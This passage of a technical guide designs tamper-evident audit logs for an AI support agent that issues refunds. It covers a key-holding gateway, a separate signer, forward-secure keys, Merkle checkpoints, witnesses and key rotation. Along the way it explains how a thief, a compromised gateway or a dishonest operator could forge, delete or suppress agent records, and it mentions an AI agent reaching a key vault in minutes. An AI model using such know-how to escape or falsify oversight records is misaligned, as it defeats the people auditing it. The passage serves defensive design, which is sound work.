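The customer stores all these files and can delete them, but can't forge replacements. The customer can also turn off logging, and CloudTrail then delivers a final digest file that can cover events up to the request to stop. When logging starts again, the new chain begins with a digest file that doesn't refer to an earlier one. If a customer turns validation off at noon on 2 January and back on at noon on 10 January, no digest files will cover the log files from those eight days. An auditor can see the gap but can't tell from the digest files what happened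 during it.

Gaps can appear without tampering. If a customer's storage permissions are wrong, CloudTrail can't deliver its files. It tries again once the customer fixes the permissions, but the late files may arrive out of order, so the chain can look broken for a while.

Another limit is that the AWS checking tool examines only log files that a digest file lists, so somebody could put a forged log file in the same storage and the tool would not check it. Anyone who opens a log file by hand needs to confirm that a digest file lists it.

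CloudTrail couldn't record the shop's agent refunding a kettle, because the agent sent that request to a payment company instead of AWS. To record such actions, the shop needs its own component placed where it can detect them.

### One refund, step by step

In a sound design, the tool gateway holds the four operational keys, the signer holds the audit signing key, and the agent holds no keys. The agent's requests to the model also go through the gateway, which adds the model provider's key.

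```
agent  ── proposed call ──>  gateway  ── request + payment key ──>  payment company
(no keys)                       │
                                └── records ──>  signer  ──>  log

(audit signing key)
```

The kettle refund now goes through seven steps:

1. The model asks for a refund of 4000 cents on order 1182, and the agent program passes this proposed call to the gateway.
2. The gateway checks the call against the shop's rules, such as whether the order is less than 30 days old and cost at least 4000 cents.
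3. The gateway sends the signer an intent record, which states what the gateway is about to do. The signer adds an identifier, the time and the digest of the previous line, then signs the record, stores it and confirms.
4. After the confirmation, the gateway attaches the payment key and sends the request, using the record's identifier as its reference.
5. The payment company makes the refund and replies.
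6. The gateway sends the signer an outcome record, which contains the company's reply and the identifier of the intent record. The signer signs and stores it.
7. The gateway passes the result to the agent.

The log gains two lines:

```
r-0002   issue_refund, intent    order 1182, 4000 cents, allowed
r-0003   issue_refund, outcome   for r-0002: refunded
```

If the rules forbid the call, as they would for the espresso machine refund, the gateway has the signer record the refusal and sends nothing to the payment company.

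*Mandato* (Racioppi, 2026) describes a gateway, still under construction, that makes the decision in step 2 without a language model. A signed document lists the tools an agent may use, the permitted values of each argument, and limits such as a total amount. The gateway allows each call, refuses it, or holds it for a person to confirm, and it refuses anything the document doesn't cover. A customer's message can't override these rules, though it can still mislead the agent into requesting a refund that they allow.

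The signer accepts records only from the gateway. If both run on the same machine, the signer can get the connecting user account from the operating system. If they run on different machines, the gateway can prove its identity with its own login key. The agent must not be able to read that key, because anyone who has it can send records to the signer.

### Why the gateway must be the only route

The log can cover all of the agent's actions only if every action has to pass through the gateway. Rhodes and Kang prove a result of this kind for a similar design, in which an "effector" is the only component that can change outside systems and a recorder signs the log. They make three main assumptions:

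- Nobody can make a change without the effector's credentials.
- The effector waits for the recorder's signed confirmation before making each change.
- Nobody has compromised the recorder's signing key.

Under these assumptions, each change *m* has a record *e* with Seal(*e*) < Commit(*m*), so the recorder sealed *e* before the change took effect. This follows because every change has to go through the effector, the effector doesn't act without a confirmation, and nobody can forge the confirmation.

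If the payment key leaks, the first assumption is false, and the proof no longer covers refunds. Rhodes and Kang include the chance of such a failure as a separate term, ε<sub>tc</sub>, in their overall security bound. This term depends on how well the company protects its credentials, and stronger signatures don't reduce it.

With Racioppi's gateway, the tool servers enforce the rule by accepting connections only from the gateway's cryptographic identity. The shop can't rely on this protection with a payment company that accepts a bearer key from anyone, so it has to keep the payment key where the agent can't access it. If the payment company allows it, the shop can also restrict the key to the gateway's network address.

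AEGIS is easier to bypass. Its library intercepts each tool call by modifying the software the agent uses to contact the model. Yuan and colleagues state that AEGIS doesn't defend against calls made outside this modified software. If the agent process held the payment key, an attacker inside that process could contact the payment company directly, and AEGIS would neither check nor record the call.

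### Why the gateway should not hold both keys

The gateway is more exposed than a small signer because it reads arguments that an attacker may have influenced, connects to outside services and parses their replies. Letting the gateway sign its own records would be simpler, but an attacker who took it over would then have both the signing key and the API key, as in the shop's original design.

Even with a separate signer, an attacker who controls the gateway can still get records signed. They can issue a refund and send the signer a false record that attributes the proposal to the agent. The signer cannot detect that the record is false, so the shop would have to notice that no customer message or model request preceded the refund.

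To stop the attacker from changing past records, the signer should set the time itself, keep the digest of the latest line in its own memory, and only add to the end of the log. The attacker then can't alter yesterday's kettle refund or insert an approval dated last week. Any false records will date from between the break-in and when the shop regains control of the gateway. A key service that signs any digest the gateway sends doesn't give this protection, because the gateway chooses what goes into the record, including the date.

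### If the system crashes between the two records

The gateway might crash at any of three points after the signer stores the intent record:

| When the gateway crashes | Whether the customer has the refund | What the log shows |
|---|---|---|
| Before sending the request | No | Intent without outcome |
| After sending the request, before the reply arrives | Possibly | Intent without outcome |
| After the reply, before the signer stores the outcome | Yes | Intent without outcome |

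The log looks the same in all three cases, so when the gateway restarts, it lists every intent without an outcome and queries the payment company about each reference. If the company has a refund marked `r-0002`, the gateway sends the signer an outcome record for the refund, with a note that the confirmation came after a restart.

If the company has no record of such a refund, the gateway can send the request again with the same reference. This is safe only if the company treats a repeated reference as the same request, as many payment companies do. Otherwise, the delayed first request could still arrive, and the customer would get 8000 cents for a 4000-cent kettle.

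Some services can't answer such a question. If an email company can't say whether it accepted a message, the shop should mark the result as unknown in the outcome record. In Sahu's format, the `success` field must be true or false, so the shop would have to explain the uncertainty in `params`.

Writing only an outcome record would save a write, but a crash after the payment would leave a refund with no record, just like one issued by a thief with the payment key. If the shop wrote only an intent record, it could not tell completed refunds from abandoned ones.

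### If the signer is unavailable

When the signer is down, the gateway can either stop making calls or carry on without signed records. At five calls a second, stopping for ten minutes would hold up 3,000 calls. Carrying on would give an attacker a reason to crash the signer before stealing anything.

The shop could set different rules for different tools while the signer is down. Refunds and emails can't easily be undone, so the gateway should hold them until the signer is back. It could keep reading orders and save the records in a queue. The shop would have to accept that an attacker who reaches the queue could delete the evidence of which customers' addresses they had read.

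An outage can also begin after the payment company has paid the refund but before the signer has stored the outcome. The gateway then has to save the outcome on disk and send it to the signer later. Until then, the signed intent record shows that the refund is unresolved.

Some systems write their logs in the background to save time. *Authenticated Workflows* (2026), a design for protecting agents with signatures, writes its audit log this way. AgentGuard's example settings send records in batches of up to 100, or every five seconds. At the shop's rate, records of up to 25 calls could be waiting to be sent. AgentGuard can store records locally as a fallback, but an attacker in the agent process may be able to delete them. Background logging also lets an action happen before its signed record exists, so Rhodes and Kang's proof no longer applies.

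A spare signer would shorten outages, but the two signers shouldn't add to the same log. Sahu's format allows only one writer per chain, because two programs writing at once would each add a different line after the same previous line. The spare signer therefore needs its own log, and the auditor's program has to check both logs.

Racioppi plans to test for lost records by restarting the gateway and interrupting its decision service during operation, then comparing the log with the calls that the tool servers received. Any call without a record will count as a defect. Racioppi has not yet reported results.

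### What a valid signature leaves open

An outcome record marked "refunded" can have a valid signature and still be wrong. The gateway might have misread the reply, or the payment company might have accepted the refund and then failed to complete it.

A record is stronger if it includes a statement signed by another party. Farley's format has an optional `evidence` field for this. A verifier may count the statement as independent support only if the other party's signature is valid, the verifier got that party's public key from somewhere other than the record, and the record's signer does not control that key. Without the last condition, the signer could create a second key, sign a statement with it, and present the statement as independent support.

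In the shop, a manager could sign approvals for late refunds with a key kept on the manager's own device. A thief with the audit signing key then couldn't forge an approval. Each signed approval has to name the order, the amount and the date. Farley warns that the same signed statement can appear in many records, so a general "late refund approved" could justify any number of refunds.

Farley's signed access decision receipt records that a policy allowed a call, but not whether the tool ran or what it returned. Farley calls for a separate record of those after the call. Readers can wrongly assume that a permitted action took place, or that somebody blocked an action with no recorded outcome.

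Signatures also can't reveal actions that nobody recorded, so Sahu's format doesn't support the claim that a log shows everything the agent did. Racioppi concedes that the gateway's operator could suppress records before an outside service timestamps them. Farley says a verifier without an external checkpoint should report only that the records it has are intact.

An auditor therefore needs evidence from outside the log to judge whether it is complete. The payment company can list every key it has issued to the shop, and the shop's network settings show whether the agent process can connect to anything except the gateway. If an old payment key still works and a developer has a copy, the agent's log may be missing refunds even if every signature in it is valid.

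### How much time this adds

Nian and colleagues argue that checking and recording each tool call is practical. In measurements they cite, AEGIS added a median of 8.3 milliseconds per call, no more than 14.7 milliseconds for 95% of calls, and no more than 23.1 milliseconds for 99%. By comparison, a call to a language model usually takes 1 to 30 seconds.

The test covered 1,000 consecutive calls on a local installation. The measured time included intercepting the call, a round trip to the gateway, scanning the arguments for signs of attack and applying the policies. Yuan and colleagues don't list signing or storing the record among the steps they timed, so the figure may not include either step. Nian and colleagues acknowledge that they developed the tools behind their evidence and that independent replication would strengthen it.

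AEGIS signs its records and links them in a hash chain, so Nian and colleagues give it the highest of their four levels of log protection. Their scale doesn't depend on where the signing key is held. A system can reach the top level with the key inside the agent process, as in AgentGuard's settings, although an attacker inside that process could forge every record.

*Agent Trust Infrastructure (ATI)* (2026) describes a design for agents that work across organizations. In its tests, all the checks for one tool call took about 0.17 milliseconds on a laptop, and most of that time was spent verifying signatures. In *Authenticated Workflows*, creating a signature took about 0.1 milliseconds, and updating a hash chain took less than 0.015 milliseconds.

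Storing an audit record in a database can take much longer than writing it in memory. *Persona-Execution Separation* (2026) reports about 0.05 milliseconds per write in memory, but a median of 6.34 milliseconds in a product that wrote to a database. The database figure comes from only 20 writes.

| Measurement | What it covers | Time added | Test conditions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yuan and colleagues | Interception, round trip, scanning and policy check | 8.3 ms (median) | 1,000 calls, local installation |
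| Rhodes and Kang | Gateway decision, then building and sealing records | About 2.7 ms (mean) | 1,000 trials per workload, one machine |
| *Agent Trust Infrastructure (ATI)* | All checks for one tool call | About 0.17 ms (mean) | 5,000 runs, one laptop |
| *Authenticated Workflows* | Creating one signature | About 0.1 ms | One 8-core machine |
| *Persona-Execution Separation* | Writing one audit record to a database | 6.34 ms (median) | 20 writes |

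If the shop's gateway is as fast as AEGIS and each of the two records takes 6.34 milliseconds to store, a rough estimate is that each tool call would take about 21 milliseconds longer, or about 2% of a one-second model call. The shop would write ten records a second, and a signer that stored them one at a time could handle about 157 a second. The log would double to 864,000 records a day. A remote key service would add a delay to every signature that these measurements don't include.

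Mistaken refusals could be a bigger problem for the shop than the delay. AEGIS blocked all 48 attacks in its test set, but it also wrongly flagged 6 of 500 harmless calls (1.2%). At that rate, the shop's gateway would flag about 5,200 legitimate calls a day. All six calls flagged in the test were database queries that looked like a known attack because they contained the word OR. The shop's three tools take only simple arguments, such as an order number, so its gateway should make fewer of these mistakes.

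## Protecting earlier records after the signing key is stolen

Placing the audit signing key carefully makes theft less likely, but the shop should also prepare for it. A thief who has the key and can write to the log can alter the kettle refund and rebuild the hash chain from that record onward, and the log will still pass every check.

A thief who steals the signing key can rewrite earlier records undetected because the same key signs old and new records, and nobody outside the organization knows what the log used to contain. One remedy is to replace the key regularly and erase each old key. Another is to store evidence of the log's earlier state where the thief can't reach it.

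In the examples below, the log starts at 10:00 on 1 December, the kettle refund is among its first records, and a thief copies the signer's key at 12:20. The gateway makes five calls a second and has the signer store an intent record and an outcome record for each.

### Changing the key and erasing the old one

Forward integrity is the property that stealing today's signing key does not allow undetected changes to earlier records. Mihir Bellare and Bennet Yee defined it in 1997. The version that is easiest to follow uses a MAC instead of a signature. The signer starts with a random secret key *k*<sub>1</sub>. At the end of each period it computes the next key with a one-way hash function, *k*<sub>i+1</sub> = H(*k*<sub>i</sub>), and erases the old one. With periods of one hour, the thief finds this at 12:20:

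| Period | Key | State at 12:20 |
|---|---|---|
| 10:00 to 11:00 | *k*<sub>1</sub>, chosen at random | Erased |
| 11:00 to 12:00 | *k*<sub>2</sub> = H(*k*<sub>1</sub>) | Erased |
| 12:00 to 13:00 | *k*<sub>3</sub> = H(*k*<sub>2</sub>) | In the signer's memory, so the thief copies it |

To alter the kettle refund, the thief needs MAC(*k*<sub>1</sub>, *m′*) for the false record *m′*. The thief has *k*<sub>3</sub>, which is H(H(*k*<sub>1</sub>)), and would have to invert H twice to recover *k*<sub>1</sub>. That is infeasible, so the thief can't alter any of the 72,000 records from the first two hours.

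The thief can compute *k*<sub>4</sub> = H(*k*<sub>3</sub>) and every later key, and so can forge records for as long as the shop keeps using the sequence. They can also change the roughly 12,000 records made between noon and 12:20, because *k*<sub>3</sub> covers the whole hour.

Shorter periods leave fewer records exposed. In *Cryptographic Support for Secure Logs on Untrusted Machines* (1998), Schneier and Kelsey change the key after every record, so a theft exposes at most the record the machine is writing at that moment. They also compute an encryption key from each record's authentication key and erase both, which stops the thief from reading earlier records. They include a different label in the hash for each purpose, as in the domain separation described earlier.

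Their scheme suits machines that are rarely online, such as an electronic wallet that logs its own actions and contacts the bank only occasionally. They point out that a machine with a fast, reliable and permanent connection doesn't need the scheme, because it can send every record to a trusted machine immediately.

Changing keys doesn't by itself stop the thief from deleting records undetected. Suppose the thief removes everything after 11:30 and attaches a new record, authenticated with *k*<sub>3</sub>, to the last remaining record. Every code is valid and the chain is unbroken. The signer can prevent this by ending each hour with a closing record that states how many records the hour contained, authenticating it with that hour's key, and then erasing the key. The thief can delete the closing record for 11:00 to 12:00 but can't write a new one without *k*<sub>2</sub>, so the verifier finds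 that the closing record is missing.

Schneier and Kelsey use a closing record for the log as a whole. They also register the start of each log with the trusted machine, so that an attacker can't delete the entire log and pretend it never existed.

### Verifying without being able to forge

As with any MAC, anyone who can check these codes can also forge them. An auditor with *k*<sub>1</sub> could compute every later key and forge the whole log. Schneier and Kelsey leave the first key with a single trusted machine. An auditor sends the latest digest and its code to that machine, which reports whether they match. This works inside a bank, but the shop's customers and insurer would all have to trust the same machine.

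Public keys remove this problem. *Logcrypt* (Holt and Seamons, 2005) shows how to use them to separate the ability to create a log from the ability to verify it. The more general tool is the forward-secure signature. *A forward-secure digital signature scheme* (Bellare and Miner, 1999) describes one in which the public key never changes and the signer updates the secret key at regular intervals. Each signature includes its period, and a thief with the current secret key can't sign for an earlier period.

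The shop could build a simple version from ordinary Ed25519 keys:

1. The signer generates one key pair for each hour of the coming year, or 8,760 pairs.
2. With a long-term key *sk*, it signs a short certificate for each pair, stating the public key and the hour it is for.
3. It erases *sk* and publishes the matching public key *pk*.
4. It signs each record with the current hour's key and attaches that hour's certificate. When the hour ends, it erases the hour's private key.

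A verifier needs only the public key, *pk*. A thief who breaks in at 12:20 gets the private keys for that hour and the rest of the year, but not those for 10:00 and 11:00. The private keys take up about 280 kilobytes at the start.

Bellare and Miner's scheme doesn't need a stored key for every period. In outline, the secret is a set of numbers that the signer squares at each update, modulo a large number *N* whose prime factors it doesn't keep. For one of those numbers and three periods:

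```
s2 = s1² mod N        s3 = s2² mod N        u = s3² mod N   (public)
```

A signature for period 1 shows, without revealing *s*<sub>1</sub>, that the signer knows a number that gives *u* when squared three times. A thief who has *s*<sub>3</sub> would need to take square roots modulo *N* to recover *s*<sub>1</sub>, which is as hard as factoring *N*. The security proof assumes that factoring *N* is hard and treats the hash function as ideal.

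*Forward-Secure Signatures with an Unbounded Number of Time Periods* (2002) explains that publishing a new public key every hour would be complicated, because someone would have to keep registering the keys in a place that is both public and trusted. The same paper notes that a signer could use an exposed key as an excuse to disown an earlier document. Forward-secure signatures weaken that excuse. If the shop's agent charged a customer twice at 10:15, the shop can't blame the double charge on a thief who arrived at 12:20.

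### Whether the old keys are really gone

This protection fails if a copy of an old key survives. Schneier and Kelsey assume that the machine can erase the old key beyond recovery each time it computes a new one, but this is hard to guarantee on a rented server.

Suppose the cloud provider takes a snapshot of the signer's disk at 10:30, while *k*<sub>1</sub> is on it. A thief who finds the snapshot three months later can compute *k*<sub>2</sub>, *k*<sub>3</sub> and every later key, and rewrite the log from its first record. A forgotten copy of an early key therefore does more damage than theft of the current one. Nightly backups, crash reports, saved images of a virtual machine's memory, and swap files (where the operating system puts data that doesn't fit in memory) can all contain such copies.

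Restoring a backup can also bring back a key the signer should no longer have. If the signer crashes and the shop restores it from the 10:30 snapshot, the signer goes back to using *k*<sub>1</sub>.

The shop can reduce the risk by keeping the current key only in memory and turning off snapshots and swap files on that machine. But the signer then loses its key whenever it restarts and has to begin a new log with a new first key. A key service is also hard to use here because it normally signs with a fixed key that the shop can't hash. The shop could create a new key in the service each day and delete the old one, but many services delay deletion in case it was a mistake, and an administrator can cancel it during the delay.

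Outsiders also can't check that the shop erased its old keys. A dishonest manager could keep *k*<sub>1</sub> and use it to rewrite the log. Forward integrity therefore gives customers little protection against the shop, even though it protects an honest shop against a later thief.

### Checkpoints outside the shop's control

An external checkpoint, stored where the shop can't rewrite it, doesn't depend on erasing anything. Sahu gives its minimum contents as the identity of the log, the number of records and the digest of the last one. The shop's first checkpoint, at 10:01, would look like this:

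```
log        support-agent
records    600
digest     H(line 600)
signature  over the three fields above
```

An auditor who later receives the log gets this checkpoint from the outside store and checks that the log has at least 600 lines and that the digest of line 600 matches the one in the checkpoint. Since each line contains the digest of the one before, a match on line 600 confirms that none of the first 600 lines has changed since the checkpoint was made.

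The auditor can now detect the thief's edit, because changing the kettle refund in line 2 changes the digest in line 3, then line 4, and so on up to line 600, where the digest no longer matches. The auditor can also detect the removal of the latest records. By 12:20 the log has 84,000 lines. If the thief deletes the last 5,000, every remaining signature and link is valid, but the auditor has a checkpoint for 84,000 records and a log of 79,000. Farley considers removal from the end the most important omission to guard against, because the record an operator would most like to hide is usually recent.

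The checkpoint's signature gives earlier records little protection, because the thief can sign a different checkpoint for the same 600 lines. The protection comes mainly from the outside store, which received the genuine checkpoint first and recorded when it arrived. The shop can therefore tell whether a record dated 10:00 existed before the theft. If the 10:01 checkpoint covers the record, it did. The auditor can reject any signed record dated 10:00 that the checkpoint doesn't cover. DigiCert similarly used the last tree head it trusted as a cutoff.

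Some records always fall after the latest checkpoint. With five calls a second, two records per call and a checkpoint every minute, a theft leaves at most about 600 records uncovered. A checkpoint every ten seconds would cut that to about 100. Even at 200 bytes each, a day's 1,440 one-minute checkpoints take up less than 300 kilobytes.

Farley warns that a checkpoint stored beside the records is worthless, since whoever deletes the records can delete the checkpoint too. The checkpoint could instead go on an auditor's server, or in a storage account with different administrators that lets the signer add files but not replace them. Sahu also mentions a timestamp token, a signed statement from an outside service that a digest existed by a certain time.

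The signer should log in to the store with a key other than the audit signing key. A thief who has only a copy of the signing key then can't send checkpoints, so records the signer makes after the theft are still reliable if a checkpoint covers them. The forward-secure schemes don't protect these later records, because a thief with the current key can sign current and future records as well as the real signer can. A thief who controls the signer itself can add false records to the log, and checkpoints will cover them like any others. The thief could also stop the checkpoints, but somebody watching the store would notice within a minute or two.

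A checkpoint can show that a record changed, but not what it originally contained. To recover the original, the shop needs a copy of the log elsewhere. At 500 bytes a record, copying the log would send about 430 megabytes a day, which the shop's connection could easily carry. Schneier and Kelsey note that only write-once media or paper, not cryptography, can prevent deletion. They cite Cliff Stoll, who attached a printer to a networked computer for this purpose.

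### Proving that one record is in the log

If the shop uses a hash chain, proving to the customer with the broken kettle that the refund is in the log means handing over every line from the refund to the next checkpoint, including other customers' orders. The shop also has to provide every line between last month's checkpoint and this morning's to prove that both belong to the same log.

A Merkle tree makes both proofs short. The signer hashes each record, then hashes the digests in pairs, then hashes those results in pairs, until one digest remains, called the root. The checkpoint contains the root in place of the last line's digest. Here is the tree for eight records, with the kettle refund as record 2:

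```
                     root
              /                \
         H(1–4)                H(5–8)
        /      \              /      \
    H(1–2)    H(3–4)      H(5–6)    H(7–8)
     /  \      /  \        /  \      /  \
    1    2    3    4      5    6    7    8
```

The shop gives the customer record 2 and three digests: the digest of record 1, H(3–4) and H(5–8). The customer hashes record 2, combines the result with the digest of record 1 to get H(1–2), combines that with H(3–4) to get H(1–4), and then adds H(5–8) in the same way to get the root. If this root matches the one in the checkpoint, the customer knows the refund is in the log without having seen the other seven records.

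Each doubling of the log adds one level to the tree and one digest to the proof. A proof for a log of a million records needs about 20 digests, because 2<sup>20</sup> is 1,048,576. At 32 bytes each, 20 digests take up 640 bytes. One day of the shop's records, 864,000 in total, fits in a tree of that height.

Crosby and Wallach (2009), in *Efficient Data Structures for Tamper-Evident Logging*, built a log of this kind and tested it on 80 million events. Proving that an event was in the log took about 3 kilobytes of data, compared with about 800 megabytes for a hash chain. The shop needs to log ten events a second, and this log handled 1,750 on one processor core, or 10,500 when another machine made the signatures.

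An auditor can also use their tree to verify that nobody rewrote the log between two checkpoints. If the first checkpoint covers records 1 to 4 and the second covers 1 to 8, the first root is H(1–4). The shop supplies H(5–8), and the auditor confirms that hashing the two together gives the second root. Other lengths need a few more digests, but the number grows only with the height of the tree.

Crosby and Wallach also let each point in the tree store the largest amount among the records below it, which would be useful for refunds. When an auditor asks for every refund above 50,000 cents, the shop returns the matching records along with the parts of the tree whose stored maximum is 50,000 or less. The auditor can then verify that the shop returned every such refund in the log.

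A Merkle tree is no better than a hash chain at stopping a thief who has the signing key, because the thief can change a record, compute a new root and sign it. The change can be detected only if somebody compares the new root with one from before the theft. Crosby and Wallach argue that a log is not tamper-evident if its owner knows that nobody will audit it.

### Two histories for two readers

A dishonest log owner can get around checkpoints by keeping two logs. Suppose the shop shows its insurer a log in which the kettle refund was 4000 cents, and shows the tax office one in which it was 400. Each log is complete, with valid signatures and its own series of checkpoints, and the shop sends each reader only the checkpoints that match their log, so neither can find anything wrong. A thief with the key could do the same. Farley's format leaves protection against this to outside mechanisms.

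The simplest defense is for the readers to compare their checkpoints. If the insurer and the tax office each have a checkpoint for 600 records and the digests differ, the same key has signed two contradictory statements. Either the shop lied or somebody misused its key. Crosby and Wallach propose that everyone who receives a checkpoint pass it on to auditors, and that at least one honest auditor examine each checkpoint.

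Witnesses do this comparison in advance. A witness is an independent organization that stores the last checkpoint it saw from a log. When a new checkpoint arrives, the witness asks for a proof that the new log extends the old one, and adds its own signature to the checkpoint only if the proof is correct. It can do this without seeing the records. A reader accepts a checkpoint only if enough witnesses have signed it.

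If a reader requires signatures from *w* of *n* witnesses, two conflicting checkpoints can both pass only if at least 2*w* − *n* witnesses sign both. One dishonest witness is enough when the reader requires two of three, but the shop would need three when the reader requires four of five. A witness doesn't verify whether a refund happened, so its signature is evidence only that everyone sees the same log.

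Schneier and Kelsey suggested a related method for a group of logging machines: each machine regularly records the others' latest digests in its own log. An attacker who wants to rewrite one log unnoticed then also has to alter its digests in the other logs. A company with many agents could do this among its own signers, but it would still own all of them.

### The Agent Flight Recorder

*Agent Flight Recorder* (Bindschaedler, Botha and Siebenbrunner, September 2026) combines several of these remedies for AI agents. It describes a prototype of about 1,500 lines that records each tool call in eight parts, including what the model proposed, which rules the system checked, who approved the call, what ran and what changed. The recorder links these events in a hash chain and groups them into batches of 100, each with its own Merkle tree. It then hashes the root of each tree together with the result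 from the previous batch and posts the new digest to a public blockchain, a ledger that many independent computers maintain. No content from the events goes on the blockchain.

In tests with 10,000 artificial events, recording one event took a median of 47.6 microseconds and used 512 bytes, compared with 20.3 microseconds and 272 bytes for plain text logging. About one event in a hundred took around 30 milliseconds because it completed a batch and the recorder had to prepare and sign the blockchain entry.

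The researchers then tampered with the log at ten positions:

| Tampering | Hash chain only | With Merkle batches | With batches posted to the blockchain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Edit an event | 90% detected | 100% | 100% |
| Delete an event | 90% | 100% | 100% |
| Swap two events | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Present a different history | 0% | 0% | 100% |

The hash chain missed changes to the final event because there is no later event to check it against. The events in this chain are not individually signed. In Sahu's format, by contrast, someone without the key could delete the last record unnoticed but could not edit it. The 100% result for Merkle batches assumes that the stored digests of a finished batch are intact, and the researchers say that detecting removal of records from the end after a break-in requires copies on another machine.

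The last row is the most relevant to a stolen key. A history that a thief has edited and re-signed is as consistent as the genuine one, and only the digests outside the recorder's control revealed the difference.

Bindschaedler and colleagues estimate the cost per 100,000 events at $6,885 on Ethereum, a large public blockchain, and $2.30 on a cheaper network that settles its transactions on Ethereum. They measured the computation on a test network and multiplied it by assumed fees. At those rates, the shop's 1,440 daily checkpoints would cost about $9,900 a day on Ethereum and about $3.30 a day on the cheaper network.

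The shop probably doesn't need a blockchain. The researchers argue that its advantage lies in disputes between two companies that have not agreed beforehand on an outside party to trust. For internal audits, they consider a hash chain on write-once storage sufficient. For a company with an agreed auditor, they say a transparency log or timestamp service may be cheaper and simpler. They did not test any of these alternatives against their own system.

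### Transparency services

A transparency service runs an append-only log for other organizations' signed statements. Unlike the agent record formats, this approach has an approved internet standard, *An Architecture for Trustworthy and Transparent Digital Supply Chains* (Birkholz, Delignat-Lavaud and colleagues, 2026). The standard focuses on statements about software, such as component lists and test results, but says its methods apply to other supply chains. Sahu's draft names it as one way to anchor an agent's log.

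To register a checkpoint, the shop would send it to the service, which verifies the shop's signature, applies its published rules and adds the statement to its log. The service then returns a receipt, a signed proof that the statement is in the log. (Sahu also calls the agent's own records receipts.) Anyone who has the service's public key can check the receipt offline. In the standard's example, the log has eight entries and the proof contains three digests, as in the kettle refund example above.

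Unlike a private checkpoint store, the service has a public history that auditors can replay to check for changes and conflicting versions. The shop can register the same statement with several services so that it doesn't have to trust any single operator. If the contents are sensitive, it can register only a digest. Birkholz and colleagues state that transparency doesn't prevent a dishonest or compromised signer from making false statements, though it makes them harder to hide afterwards.

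Sigstore, a project for signing software, runs a public log of this type called Rekor. According to Farley, a proof of concept has submitted agents' decision records to it. Sigstore released a redesigned version, Rekor v2, in October 2025. NVIDIA's *Rekor v2 Signing* explains that Rekor v2 starts a new log each year and freezes the old one, which keeps proofs and monitoring manageable. Sigstore's *Rekor v2* presents built-in witnessing as a stronger guarantee that the log only grows, and Sigstore's *Releases* page shows that a November update enabled witnessing.

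Farley relies on Rekor's signed timestamp to show when a record existed. Rekor v2 no longer supplies one with each entry, so the shop would need a separate timestamp service. It should also submit only checkpoints, because customers' orders shouldn't appear in a public log. Sigstore lets organizations run Rekor privately, but the shop would control any copy it ran itself.

### What each remedy protects

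| Remedy | Records from before the theft | Records made while the thief has the key | After the shop replaces the key |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed key and hash chain | None are safe from rewriting | The thief can forge any of them | Every record under the old key remains doubtful |
| Forward-secure keys | Safe up to the last key that the signer truly erased | The thief can forge any of them | Earlier periods still verify, even without outside help |
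| External checkpoints | Safe up to the last checkpoint | Reliable once covered if the thief has only a copy of the key; not if the thief controls the signer | The auditor can reject any old-key record that no checkpoint covers |
| Checkpoints with witnesses | The same, and the owner can't show different readers different logs | The same, and false records can't later disappear unnoticed | The same, without having to trust one store |

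The shop is always online, so one-minute checkpoints are the better first choice. They work with ordinary Ed25519 signatures and a normal key service, and they limit the shop's ability to rewrite earlier records as well as the thief's. Forward-secure keys are more useful for an agent on a ship or a factory floor that may go days without a connection, because they protect its earlier records even when it can't send checkpoints.

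## Issuing, rotating and revoking the two kinds of key

An auditor can still trust a checkpointed record after somebody steals the key that signed it. To check the signature, the auditor needs the public key, perhaps years after the shop destroyed the private one. Nobody needs an old payment key once the payment company stops accepting it. The shop therefore needs different routines for the two keys, both in ordinary use and after a leak.

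### How long each key should last

Suppose the shop starts using an audit signing key on 1 December 2026, signs with it for two years, and keeps every record for seven years. The signer destroys the private key at the end of November 2028. In November 2035, a customer could still dispute a refund made on the key's last day, so the public key has to remain available for nine years.

NIST's draft guidance suggests these lifetimes:

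| Key | Private or secret part | Public part |
|---|---|---|
| Signature key, such as the audit signing key | At most about one to three years, after which the owner destroys it | Several years, for as long as people need to check signatures |
| Authentication key, such as the one the gateway uses to log in to the signer | One or two years | Usually the same |
| Authorization key, roughly the payment key | No more than two years | The same, if there is one |

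NIST describes these as rough guidelines. They depend less on the algorithm's strength than on how well the owner guards the key, since someone is more likely to obtain a key within two years than within one. A shorter life also limits how many records one theft puts in doubt. The shop signs 864,000 records a day, or about 315 million in a year and 26 million in a month.

Agents' access credentials can be much shorter-lived. Jones and Hardt's standard for bearer tokens recommends a lifetime of an hour or less. Workload identities, which the surrounding infrastructure issues to running programs, typically have a similar lifetime. *Accelerating the Adoption of Software and AI Agent Identity and Authorization* (Booth, Fisher and colleagues, 2026) names SPIFFE, a framework for issuing such identities, and SPIRE, software that implements it, as one way to identify agents. SPIRE's certificates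 last an hour by default, and programs automatically get new ones before the old ones expire.

The shop's gateway could connect to the shop's order database with a workload identity. But the payment company may accept only a static API key, which the shop has to replace itself, perhaps every 90 days.

Even a key that expires after an hour lasts long enough for a thief as fast as the AI agent that reached a key vault in five minutes. Against such a thief, the shop has to rely on narrow permissions, a spending limit and quick cancellation. Short lifetimes help most with keys that leak and go unnoticed, for example in an old version of a program.

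An audit signing key could also last just an hour, as in the forward-secure scheme with a certificate for each hour. But the shop shouldn't sign records with the gateway's workload identity key, because the gateway also uses it to answer login challenges, and each key should have one purpose. I think a separate signing key that lasts a year or two is a reasonable compromise for most small companies.

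### Replacing a key on schedule

To replace the payment key without interrupting refunds, the shop needs a short period in which both the old and new keys work:

1. The shop creates a new key with the same narrow permissions.
2. The gateway switches to it.
3. The shop checks that no requests are still arriving with the old key.
4. The shop cancels the old key.

For the audit signing key, the people who check records have to be ready before the signer switches:

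1. The signer generates a new key pair, so the private key never has to travel.
2. The shop publishes the new public key with its start date and gives verifiers time to fetch it.
3. The signer closes the old log with a final record, and sends a checkpoint to the outside store.
4. The signer starts a new log with the new key and destroys the old private key.
5. The shop marks the old public key as retired but leaves it on the published list.

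The shop shouldn't re-sign old records with the new key. In Farley's format, each record holds a digest of the previous record's contents and signature, so a re-signed record would no longer match the digest in the next record.

NIST rules out archiving a private signature key and discourages backing one up in most cases. A signer that loses its key can generate another, and the old public key still verifies the old records. A backup would mainly create another copy that could be stolen. Decryption keys are different, since losing the only copy can make data permanently unreadable.

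A forgotten expiry date can stop the agent, because the gateway holds refunds when the signer can't sign. NIST reports significant outages from expired certificates that had no recorded owner. NIST requires an inventory of all long-term keys, which should list each key's owner, purpose, algorithm, length and expiry date. The inventory should not contain the private keys.

### Who may create, use and administer each key

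The employee who manages the agent's access to money should not also manage the evidence of what the agent did with it. One way to divide the work is:

| Task | Payment key | Audit signing key |
|---|---|---|
| Create or replace | The payments administrator | The log administrator, with a second person's approval |
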